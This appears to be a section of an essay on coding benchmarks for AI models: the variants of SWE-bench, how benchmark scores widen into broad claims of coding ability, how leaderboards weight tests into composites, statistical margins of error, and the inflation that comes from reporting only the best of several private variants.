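| Version | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Median lines changed in the human fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | 12 | Python | about 15 |
| Verified (2024) | 500 | 12 | Python | 4 |
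| Multimodal (2024) | 619 | 17 | mainly JavaScript | 27 |
| Multilingual (2025) | 300 | 42 | nine, including Java, Go and Rust | 10 |
| Pro (2025) | 1,865 | 41 | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go | 55 |

The medians for Verified and Pro are Raykar's, while the others come from the benchmarks' makers, who may have counted lines a little differently.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, wrote that the original benchmark "reflects only a fraction of real-world applications". Their tasks come from software that displays things such as maps, diagrams and website components. An issue might include a screenshot of a broken layout, and 69 tasks include tests that compare the resulting web page with a reference image pixel by pixel. Human reviewers judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks that had images in the issue. The tasks also take longer, with 44% estimated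 at over an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. The SWE-bench website now lists 480 tasks for this version.

Kabir Khandpur developed SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team, using SWE-bench's method of collecting tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that scores on Python tasks overstate what a model can do in other languages, but the new tasks may also be harder for other reasons, and nobody had rated their difficulty. Khandpur says the fixes are still small because the method selects well-defined problems with unambiguous tests, and such problems tend to need only a few lines of code.

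*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) notes that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified require changing only one or two lines. Its own benchmark excludes very small edits, and the reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The tasks come from public projects and 18 private codebases bought from startups.

These larger tasks come with much more detailed instructions. In one, the model has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue of books. The model receives a description of the problem and a list of requirements written by people. The list includes the name of a function to create, the fields to collect for each book, and an instruction to log a warning and skip the book if Google returns several matches. In an ordinary project, the engineer might well make these decisions.

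When Deng and colleagues removed the extra instructions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to narrow tests that reject valid solutions, such as code that uses different function names. That is plausible, but the pass rate would also fall if the models made worse decisions when they had to work out the requirements themselves.

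Benchmark makers became more ambitious as the tasks grew. Deng and colleagues present SWE-bench Pro as advancing the pursuit of "truly autonomous software engineering agents at a professional level". But they say their main evaluation measures the ability to implement a change from detailed instructions, not to resolve ambiguity. They list tests of code quality and collaboration as future work.

Multimodal, Multilingual and Pro keep the basic design of the original. Each task reconstructs a change that people have already made and is graded with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Other benchmarks depart further from that design. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 long tasks. An attempt uses an average of 27.2 million tokens (the short units of text that models process), and leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. The SWE-bench team released ProgramBench in May 2026 to test whether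 models can build substantial programs from scratch.

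## How a benchmark score becomes a claim about coding ability

The claim attached to a benchmark score can become broader each time someone describes the benchmark or the score, even though the number stays the same. The makers choose a name for the benchmark and describe it in an abstract. A company that tests a model on it puts the score in a results table, perhaps under the heading "agentic coding", and summarizes the table in an announcement. Journalists and bloggers write headlines based on the announcement, and a firm choosing a tool for its programmers may read only those headlines.

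Shibaev and colleagues call the mismatch between benchmark scores and claims of general coding ability the "meaning gap". By general coding ability they mean a common factor that would explain why models that do well on one programming task tend to do well on others. They say the gap arises because people who build models generalise from scores to statements about capability, and a wider audience then amplifies those statements. Their research concerns the generalisation, and they suggest that the amplification deserves a separate sociological study.

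### Qwen3-Coder, from eight tasks to a victory

Shibaev and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team reported results on eight coding-related tasks, five of which were issue resolution in the style of SWE-bench. The team's announcement described the model as having "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks" (agentic tasks require many steps and the use of tools). A post on the Digital Applied blog then claimed that Chinese models "aren't just competing—they're winning", citing Qwen3-Coder's score of 67% on SWE-bench against 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Shibaev and colleagues find each step understandable on its own, but together the steps turned a narrow measurement into a claim of general superiority at coding.

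Qwen made three claims of different scope in the announcement. The narrowest, in a passage about training, is that the model achieved the best result among open-source models on SWE-bench Verified without test-time scaling (extra computation on each task, such as making several attempts and picking one). A broader claim near the top is that the model leads other open models in "Agentic Coding" and two further categories, with results "comparable to Claude Sonnet 4", a model from Anthropic. The broadest claim, one sentence earlier, is of "exceptional performance", with no test or rival named.

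The blog's claim of "winning" therefore goes further than Qwen's, which was only first place among open models, which anyone can download, and rough parity with one closed model. The blog compared against a different model, GPT-4.1. Its headline, "Chinese AI models beat GPT-4", names yet another model, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the score belongs to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two years later.

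The narrower wording was easy to omit. On the day of the release, Willison (2025) quoted the announcement's opening in *Qwen3-Coder*, a post on a weblog about software and language models. The quotation stops at "coding and agentic tasks", just before the sentence containing "among open models".

Other accounts kept more of the original claim. On the model's Hugging Face page, Qwen claimed "significant performance among open models". Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Cutting-Edge AI Coding Model Qwen3-Coder* reports "competitive results" against leading models on key benchmarks, while a caption in The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date* refers to "top scores in agentic coding". The headline of *Can Alibaba's Qwen3-coder be China's latest salvo*, in the trade publication CRN Asia, refers to a "global AI arms race", but the article attributes to Alibaba only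 the narrow claim about open-source models and SWE-bench Verified.

Qwen's original announcement contained both broad and narrow wordings of the claim, and every later writer could choose between them. CRN Asia's article was more exact than the announcement's opening lines, so the claim did not widen steadily with each retelling.

Qwen also described using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model for the multi-step work that tasks such as SWE-bench require. The team's system could run 20,000 practice environments at once. This training may well produce a better programming model, but because it was so similar to the tests, the five issue-resolution results are weaker evidence about other kinds of programming.

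### "Agentic coding" in September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the same week in early September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observes that someone who looked only at the published benchmarks might conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the companies reported 75.4% for Muse Spark, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

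DeepSWE requires an agent to change open-source projects. People wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, and hand-written tests check how the changed software behaves. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about one and a half tasks. Marie adds that the four figures do not come from one controlled experiment, since the models ran with different software around them and the companies disclosed only some of the conditions.

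OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra contains four coding benchmarks, according to Berndt and colleagues, and they test quite different things. Besides DeepSWE, the report includes FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks written by the maintainers of 36 projects and tests whether a model can produce code that they would merge. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, and not all of them involve coding in a software project. In SWE-Atlas-QnA, the model answers questions about an existing codebase. Understanding unfamiliar code is part of software engineering, the "SWE" in the name, but a model could do well on this benchmark without being able to write a working patch.

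Companies also use different benchmarks to measure "coding". Of the nine coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined, only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only Google's report includes Vibe Code Bench, which has models build whole web applications, and only Anthropic's includes any version of SWE-bench. Two companies can therefore both say that their model is better at coding than its predecessor when they have tested largely different work.

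Headlines leave out even more. *Alibaba's Qwen Beats OpenAI, Google in AI Coding Rank* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Max came fourth on the Code Arena WebDev leaderboard, behind several Claude models and ahead of the listed entries from OpenAI and Google. Jungco explains near the beginning of the article that the leaderboard concerns building web apps, and warns that the result does not put Alibaba ahead in AI overall. A reader who sees only the headline would not learn that the ranking is limited to web apps or that Qwen came fourth.

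The last step, from headline to purchase, is the least documented. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that companies decide which tools to buy using the same scores that AI labs use to promote their models. Shibaev and colleagues write more tentatively that a broadened claim "may influence deployment decisions". Raykar notes that Claude's score of 80% on SWE-bench did not mean that it got 80% of Raykar's own requests right at the first attempt. A buyer could easily misread the score this way, but a pass rate is a probability of success only for tasks like those in the benchmark.

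### What nine benchmarks are meant to measure

Readers could catch much of this widening if every benchmark came with a clear statement of what it measures. Berndt and colleagues found such a statement for two benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For six others, they inferred a label from the makers' task descriptions. They set FrontierSWE aside because its introductory blog post had too little information.

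| Benchmark | Target label | Basis | What the tasks involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering capability | stated | larger changes to repositories, from short descriptions |
| FrontierCode | Coding capability | inferred | changes that a maintainer would merge |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering capability | inferred | answering questions about code, writing tests, refactoring |
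| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering capability | stated | resolving issues in nine languages |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug fixing capability | inferred | resolving issues that involve images, mainly in JavaScript |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development capability | inferred | changing repositories according to issue descriptions |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line use capability | inferred | completing tasks in a terminal |
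| Vibe Code Bench | Web development capability | inferred | building web applications from a description |

Berndt and colleagues added the word "capability" to every label for consistency, so the table doesn't show how strongly each benchmark's makers worded their own claims. It does show that labels match tasks only loosely, since the three versions of SWE-bench share one basic design but have labels ranging from bug fixing to software engineering.

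The label for SWE-bench Pro comes from a sentence in which its makers say it more faithfully reflects the complexity and variety of real software projects. Another reader might have chosen "issue resolution". One team member did the reading, combined with an analysis by a language model, so any single inferred label should not be relied on heavily. It is more certain that six of the eight labels had to be inferred. Berndt and colleagues regard this as a measurement problem, because readers who don't know the intended construct cannot judge whether the tasks cover it.

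Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate. Vibe Code Bench has an automated agent test each finished application in a browser by working through sequences of actions that a user might take. A sequence counts as successful if at least 90% of its steps work. The score is the average share of successful sequences, so an application that mostly works gets some credit.

Berndt and colleagues have good reason not to call any of the benchmarks invalid. Their study is preliminary, and they did not systematically check how the makers validated their tests, so they caution against assuming that the makers did not validate them.

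### The review of 445 benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues is far larger, although little of it concerns code. It began with 46,114 articles from six conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened them down to 522. The 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

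In 78.2% of the articles, the makers defined what they were trying to measure. That rate is much higher than two in eight, though the two teams may have counted different things as definitions. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in their articles to be contested, because the term has either many possible meanings or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of all the articles with a widely accepted definition. In 61.2% of the articles, the thing measured was a composite of several abilities. Coding ability would also be a composite, so a single score for it doesn't show which of its parts a model is good at.

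Bean and colleagues give two figures for convenience sampling, the practice of using whatever data is readily available. In their results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" relied on it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In their recommendations, the figure is 27.0%. Either the recommendations leave out the 12.3%, or the passage in the results is wrong. The slip is small, but it shows how easily a number can lose its qualification, even in a careful paper about that kind of problem.

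The figures also depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The share of articles with some evidence of construct validity, 53.4%, could therefore easily be a few points higher or lower. The share that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 16.0%, depends less on judgment because it is fairly easy to see whether an article includes them.

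These results suggest that a benchmark's scores can lack caveats from researchers even before companies and journalists repeat them, if the benchmark has no agreed definition and no error bars.

### Senior SWE-Bench and the modesty of benchmark makers

HumanEval's makers were fairly careful about what their test measured, and the broad language came mostly from others. Not all benchmark makers have been as careful. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues, and later stopped using it. In the heading of *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI says the benchmark "no longer measures frontier coding capabilities", which implies that it once did. OpenAI also writes that the industry had widely used it to measure progress on "autonomous software engineering tasks".

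The name Senior SWE-Bench is itself a large claim about what the benchmark measures. The data company Snorkel AI released the benchmark in July 2026 with researchers from Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The website, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, opens with the question "We treat agents like senior engineers, so why evaluate them like junior engineers?" In its press release, Snorkel AI (2026) said that the best models fail to complete tasks with "senior-level correctness and taste" more than 75% of the time.

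The name is partly justified. The 100 tasks come from recent pull requests in twelve open-source projects. Engineers with over 100 earlier contributions to the same project wrote most of these pull requests. The makers often combined several pull requests into one larger task. They kept the instructions short. On their website, they contrast the 6,008-character instruction for SWE-bench Pro's Google Books task with a 639-character chat message of the kind an engineer might send.

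Short instructions make grading harder. In the talk *Senior SWE-Bench* (Snorkel AI, 2026), project leader Henry Ehrenberg described a feature that lets an evaluation run in several steps. The original programmer had the software look for a folder named "steps". A solution that used "phases" would work just as well but fail a test written in advance. Senior SWE-Bench therefore has a second AI agent read the submitted code and write tests to fit it, following a human expert's instructions. A language model then judges the code's quality by comparing it with the rest of the project and with the human solution. To count as a "tasteful solve", the code must pass the tests and meet several quality standards.

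The standard for taste is lower than the press release suggests. Ehrenberg compared it to getting better than a D on an A-to-F scale, and said that code passes if it is "not materially poor". A pass is therefore weak evidence that the code reaches senior level, although a failure is good evidence that it falls short. The tasks also begin after someone has decided what to build and end with a patch, so they leave out other parts of a senior engineer's job, such as reviewing other people's code, training junior colleagues and sometimes talking a manager out of a bad project. A senior engineer might well respond to a 639-character request by asking a question.

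"Senior" has no settled meaning even for people. In a discussion of *Senior SWE-Bench* on the forum Hacker News, the commenter danpalmer wrote that the industry is "terrible at assessing engineering levels" and that benchmarks should be more precise about what they test. Another commenter, jonathanleane, asked what a competent human would score. That is the obvious comparison for a test named after a human rank, but a leaderboard of models does not provide it.

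Which model looked like the best senior engineer also depended on the choice of score. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported a tasteful solve rate of 29.1% for Fable 5 and 15.9% for GPT-5.5. On the basic solve rate, which leaves out the judge of taste and design preferences, GPT-5.5 led by 56.8% to 46.5%. Both rates are reasonable summaries of the same attempts. A buyer who reviews and tidies up all AI-written code might care more about the basic rate, although the headline used the tasteful rate. On a later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page, Opus 5.5 ranks first on both, with a tasteful rate of 39.3% and a basic rate of 61.8%.

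Ehrenberg acknowledged several limitations in the talk. Grading adds cost and time, and because language models do part of it, the same submission may get different results. The team ran every model in one simple harness and found that some did somewhat better with their own companies' tools. The word "Senior" appears wherever people cite the score, but readers learn about these limitations only if they read or hear the talk.

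Some people cite benchmark scores for more than the scores can support. In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, Luu asks readers, as an exercise, to work out what is wrong with Senior SWE-Bench and DeepSWE. Luu keeps seeing people cite these two benchmarks to "prove" that their favourite model is better than other people's favourites, or treat them as generally good benchmarks. This is one observer's impression, not a count, but it suggests that stating a construct is not enough to prevent overreading. DeepSWE is one of the two benchmarks for which Berndt and colleagues found an explicitly stated construct, though that construct, software engineering capability, is broad and does little to discourage overreading.

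### Why the qualifications disappear

The best-documented cause is that people copy a number without the conditions that produced it. Marie compared the results tables from the September 2026 launches and found that OpenAI's table repeats a series of Terminal-Bench scores from Anthropic's. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE also matches the one in Anthropic's technical report. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test conditions are the same, but often they aren't. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Opus 5, while Meta's table gives the same model 50.3%. Copying either figure under the heading "AutomationBench" leaves out whatever accounts for the 23-point difference.

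Lack of space is another likely cause. Shibaev and colleagues point out that companies have limited time for testing and need to keep their reports readable. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5 gives results for two coding benchmarks. The technical report on Qwen3, an earlier family of Alibaba models, gives four, none of which involves working in a repository. Academic researchers also have page limits and small computing budgets, and every additional benchmark means setting up more software. The small number of benchmarks is documented, but the reasons for it are the researchers' own account. That account is plausible and comes from people who do this work, but they did not survey anyone.

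Incentives probably help explain why the labels are so broad. Lack of space does not, because "bug fixing" is shorter than "software engineering". Companies use coding scores to promote their models, as Ganhotra writes, and a broad claim makes better advertising. Qwen's announcement fits this explanation, with its broadest claim in the opening paragraph and its narrowest in the technical part. But one announcement is weak evidence, and the writer may have just wanted a readable first paragraph.

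Academic habits may also contribute. According to *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, an article in Communications of the ACM, neither HumanEval nor SWE-bench necessarily reflects competence in everyday software engineering. The article conjectures that they became so popular because machine-learning researchers prefer large benchmarks that a computer can score automatically. This would explain the choice of narrow tests better than it explains the broad claims. But the choice could still lead to the claims, since researchers who rarely use other kinds of test may come to treat the ones they have as the definition of coding.

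The effect of names is also a conjecture, but it is easy to test. Researchers could show two groups of engineering managers the same score, labelled "Senior SWE-Bench" for one group and with a plain description of the tasks for the other, and ask each group what work they would give the model.

SWE-bench addressed HumanEval's narrow scope, and LiveCodeBench addressed contamination, which could suggest that the field corrects itself. Shibaev and colleagues are sceptical, because researchers first raised concerns about leaked solutions and poor tests in SWE-bench in 2024, and it was still the most popular benchmark of its kind in August 2026. The leading companies, however, have moved on to harder and more varied tests. SWE-bench Verified is not among the nine benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues collected from the three companies' reports in October 2026. The usual labels are still "coding"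 and "software engineering".

### When a short label is fair

Describing the tasks in full every time a score is mentioned is impractical and often unnecessary. Even Shibaev and colleagues, who coined the term "meaning gap", accept that a large and consistent benchmark difference is often reasonable shorthand for a difference in capability when two models are far apart, such as a leading commercial system and a small baseline. Stronger models tend to do better on most programming tasks. In their experiments, for example, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters beat the 7-billion-parameter version on all five kinds of task, so calling the larger model better at coding is unlikely to mislead anyone.

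Using a benchmark score as shorthand for coding ability becomes unreliable when models have similar scores, which is also when buyers most want help. A difference of one and a half tasks on DeepSWE is too small to justify calling Muse Spark better at coding than GPT-6 Astra. Shibaev and colleagues add that a model slightly ahead on SWE-bench can be worse at completing or repairing code.

Qwen3-Coder scored 67% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. If the 500 tasks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 12.4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, so they are not fully independent, but the gap is wide enough to allow for some dependence. If both models ran under comparable conditions, the blog had good grounds for saying that Qwen3-Coder resolved more issues in Python libraries. To say that it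 was better at coding, the blog would have needed a similar lead on other kinds of programming task, and it cited only one benchmark.

The defence also applies only to comparisons between models. Even a very large gap does not show that the better model is "exceptional" or works at a "senior" level. Those words place a model on an absolute scale, so using them requires evidence of where good human work would fall on that scale.

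## How leaderboards combine tests into one coding score

Many people compare models on a leaderboard instead of reading each company's results. Some leaderboards average several tests into one coding score, while others rank models by a single test or by people's votes. They also differ a good deal in what they count as coding.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two coding scores. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index of coding agents, in which each row is a model with a particular harness and settings. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a broader index of models, in which coding makes up a quarter of the total. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has visitors vote on which of two models built the better web application. The SWE-bench team runs the official leaderboard for its benchmarks.

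| Leaderboard | Basis of the coding score | Weights | Harness | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66), SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (124) | one third each | differs between rows | 2.1, November 2026 |
| Intelligence Index, coding category | FrontierCode 2.0 (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66) | 60% and 40% | one fixed harness per test | 5.0.1, November 2026 |
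| Code Arena, web development | people's votes on pairs of applications | none set | Arena's own environment | snapshot of 19 June 2026 |
| SWE-bench | share of issues resolved, with a separate board for each version | no composite | same for all models in the default view | full rerun in February 2026 |

### What each board counts as coding

Artificial Analysis' two scores, both from November 2026, combine different sets of tests. A third of the agent index comes from SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, in which an agent answers questions about a codebase and fails the task if it changes any of the project's tracked files. The coding category of the Intelligence Index does not include this test. Both scores include Terminal-Bench, whose tasks extend to system administration, security and scientific computing. Berndt and colleagues labelled it a test of command-line use.

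The mixture also changes quickly. The agent index began in May 2026 and reached its eighth version in November. To test changes to a codebase, it first used a version of SWE-bench Pro, then DeepSWE and then FrontierCode. In July, Artificial Analysis stopped giving partial credit for answers about codebases. An answer now has to meet every criterion for its task, about ten on average, so an agent's score could fall even if the agent hadn't changed.

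The Intelligence Index changed too. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench had twice the weight of SciCode, a test of scientific programming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two had equal weights in September, and FrontierCode replaced SciCode in October. "Coding" scores from June and November therefore measure different quantities.

LiveBench, which tests models in several subjects and refreshes its questions, defines its coding category differently. In the paper *LiveBench*, the category consists of contest problems taken from LiveCodeBench and a code-completion task. The later leaderboard has a separate category for agentic coding. Aigazine reported that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 79.65 in coding and 63.33 in agentic coding. The agentic tasks may be harder, but the model's "LiveBench coding score" is about 8 points higher if it means the coding category alone than if it means the average of the two.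 According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has fixed tasks and grading rules, so comparisons are safest within one release.

The SWE-bench leaderboard scores each version of the benchmark separately, so it doesn't need to weight them. Its default view shows results for models that were all run in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. A menu switches to the full leaderboard, which also lists systems that make several attempts or review their own patches. According to the SWE-bench Verified page, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable.

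### How weights can change the winner

A composite score is usually a weighted average. With three tests, it is

*I* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃

where each *s* is a test score, each *w* is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two invented agents, A and B, take tests of code changes, terminal tasks and questions about a codebase. The last two columns apply the weights from Artificial Analysis' two scores.

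| Agent | Code changes | Terminal tasks | Questions | Equal weights | 60%, 40%, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 54 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 46 |

With equal weights, B leads by 3 points even though A is better on two of the three tests, because B's 24-point lead on questions outweighs A's leads of 10 and 5 points on the other two. Without the questions, A leads by 8 points. If code changes and terminal tasks split the remaining weight equally, the agents tie when questions get about 24% of the total.

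Both calculations are correct, and we can't tell from the test results which one to use. Giving questions a third of the weight treats understanding code as a large part of coding, while giving them no weight treats coding as producing working changes. Even equal weights reflect a choice about what coding means, as does the decision to include three tests rather than five.

A test's influence on the ranking depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its stated weight. If agents range from 20 to 70 on one test and only from 55 to 60 on another, the first will largely decide the ranking even if both have the same weight. The weight of each task also depends on how many tasks are in its test. In the Coding Agent Index, the 66 terminal tasks together count as much as the 132 FrontierCode tasks, so each terminal task counts twice as much as a FrontierCode task. Solving one more terminal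 task in all three attempts adds half a point to the index.

The index also averages scores with different meanings. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA score each attempt as a pass or a fail. FrontierCode-AA gives zero to an attempt that fails a blocking check (one where failure would stop a maintainer from merging the code) and between 70% and 100% to any other. An agent can therefore score 60 by passing the blocking checks in 60% of its attempts and getting full marks on those, or by passing them in about 86% and getting 70% on each. The second agent might be more useful to a firm whose programmers tidy up the code anyway.

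### Votes instead of tests

Code Arena uses visitors' votes instead of hidden tests. A visitor asks for an application, such as a chess game that highlights legal moves and detects checkmate, and two models build it. The visitor tries both and votes for one. LMArena, which operates the site, says in *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* that voters consider the application's design, whether it works, how easy it is to use and how well it matches the request. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page, voters on the earlier version of the site also saw applications with errors. A faulty application can therefore win if the other one is worse.

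A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into ratings. On the scale usual for such ratings, it predicts that model A will beat model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* stands for a model's rating. In the June 2026 snapshot from Arena (2026), based on 391,241 votes, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1654 and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1593. This 61-point gap means that voters would prefer Fable 5's application about 59% of the time, leaving ties aside. It does not show how many of either model's applications worked.

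Votes and tests catch different faults. A voter will notice an ugly or confusing page, which hidden tests normally don't check for. But a voter who plays one quick game of chess may never discover that the program gets castling wrong. Preferences also depend on the setting. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on code completions shown to them while they programmed. Its ranking differed notably from those of fixed benchmarks and other preference-based leaderboards.

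Arena sets no weights, but the mix of requests effectively weights the overall ranking. Arena analysed more than 250,000 requests and sorted them into seven overlapping categories. About 29% asked for something modelled on an existing product or interface, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows, and 15.3% asked for simulations. GPT-5.5 did especially well at simulations and games, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out at marketing websites and consumer applications. If the share of requests for games and simulations keeps shrinking, as it has been, the overall ranking will depend more on the kinds of work that suit Muse Spark, even though nobody has decided that this work matters more.

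### How far a score can move by chance

A different sample of tasks of the same kind would have given each model a somewhat different score. The standard error for a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks is 1.8 percentage points, by the formula given earlier, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, here about 3.5 points. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, so the interval for a model that passes 50% of them is about 12 points either way. A test of that size can barely distinguish a model at 50% from one at 60% on its own.

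*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the rerun covers the original 2,294 tasks, but SWE-bench's site lists 500 for that leaderboard view. At a score of 80%, the margin of error would be 1.6 points with 2,294 tasks and 3.5 points with 500.

Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the error from chance variation between attempts but not the error from the choice of tasks. If a model had an even chance of passing each of the 66 terminal tasks, three attempts would cut the margin of error from 12 points to 7. If it always passed half the tasks and always failed the others, repeating them would add no information and the margin would still be 12 points. Real models fall between these two cases.

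Comparing two models' separate confidence intervals can overstate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Both models have usually been tested on the same tasks, so a hard task tends to lower both scores. Suppose model A passes 410 of 500 tasks and model B passes 400. If they had been tested on separate samples of tasks, the margin of error on their 2-point difference would be about 4.9 points. If they were tested on the same tasks and their results differed on only 30, with A alone passing 20 and B alone passing 10, the standard error of the difference would be √(30 − 10²/500)/500, or 1.1 points. The margin would then be about 2.1 points, so the difference would still fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If their results had differed on 100 tasks, with the same 2-point difference overall, the margin would be 3.9 points. Calculating the margin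 for shared tasks requires the results for each task, not just the two totals.

Arena publishes an interval with each rating. In a February 2026 snapshot (Arena, 2026), the top two models were rated 1567 ± 17 and 1560 ± 15, so either could have been first. The model listed sixth could have ranked anywhere from fourth to eleventh.

These margins apply only to tasks like the ones tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63% on SWE-bench Verified, with an interval of roughly 59% to 67% for similar Python issues. That interval does not apply to Java or Rust, so the model's 43% on SWE-bench Multilingual does not contradict it.

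### Choosing the best of several private results

A company can also get a higher score by chance if it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes on their answers to all kinds of prompts, using data from about 2 million contests between 243 models. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Arena did not require companies to publish every variant's results.

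Even if all the variants are equally good, their measured ratings will differ by chance, and the highest will usually be too high. The highest of ten ratings will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rating, and the highest of 27 about 2 standard errors above. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every result permanently and limit the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest.

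In its reply, Arena said that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. This estimate is plausible, because the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, which is 11 points if the standard error is 5. Arena also pointed out that the variants may differ in quality, in which case testing helps a company find its best model.

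Both sides accept that picking the highest rating inflates it at first, and disagree mainly about how much this matters. Inflation of 11 points is small beside the 61-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but larger than the 7-point gap between the top two models that February. New votes remove the inflation, but a company may announce its rank on the day of release, before those votes arrive. Since May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* has called for ratings to be marked "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, but only if more than ten models were in private testing at once. With ten variants, too few to trigger the label, and a standard error of 5, the expected inflation is still nearly 8 points.

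Collecting new votes cannot establish what the rating measures. The Decoder quoted the operators as saying that it is a good thing if private testing helps companies suit their models to millions of people's preferences. That is a reasonable defence of a ranking of preferences, but a weaker one if readers take the ranking as a measure of coding ability, because a company could gain places by choosing the variant that designs the most attractive pages. Choosing the best of several results would have the same effect on any coding benchmark, although Singh and colleagues did not study Code Arena.

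### The case for averaging

A composite reduces the effect of one test's flaws. If Terminal-Bench wrongly rejects an agent's valid solutions to three tasks, the agent loses 4.5 points on that test but only 1.5 on the Coding Agent Index. Averaging also reduces the effect of chance. If an agent scores 50% on each of the three tests, and each is treated as pass-or-fail with one attempt per task, the margin of error for the average is about 6 points, half the margin for Terminal-Bench alone. Training a model for one of the tests also directly affects only a third of the index.

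Averaging several test scores does not show that they reflect a common ability, and it does not remove a flaw that the tests share. Artificial Analysis uses the same model, GPT-6 Luna, to judge both FrontierCode-AA and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, though with different settings. If that model favours a certain style of code or explanation, the bias could affect two thirds of the index. An attempt that ends in a safety refusal scores zero on all three tests, although refusing to exploit a security flaw isn't a failure of coding skill. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of blocked attempts, so readers can work out the most that refusals could have lowered a score.

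A composite also gives someone choosing among dozens of agents a single number for making a shortlist. An average over three kinds of task is a better basis for that than whichever single score a company chose to advertise. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises reading the index alongside the separate scores, and says that the highest-ranked agent will not be best for every workflow. A firm that only wants code changes can leave out the question-answering score and recalculate the average from the other published scores.

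## What moves a score besides coding skill

Faulty tests, solutions that a model saw in training, and the harness can all cause differences in coding scores that don't reflect coding skill (construct-irrelevant variance). Researchers have studied these problems most closely in SWE-bench Verified (500 Python issues) and the public part of SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks).

### Tests that reject working code

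Programmers usually write the tests in a pull request to confirm that one particular fix works. When a benchmark reuses them as hidden tests, they may fail a different fix that works just as well.

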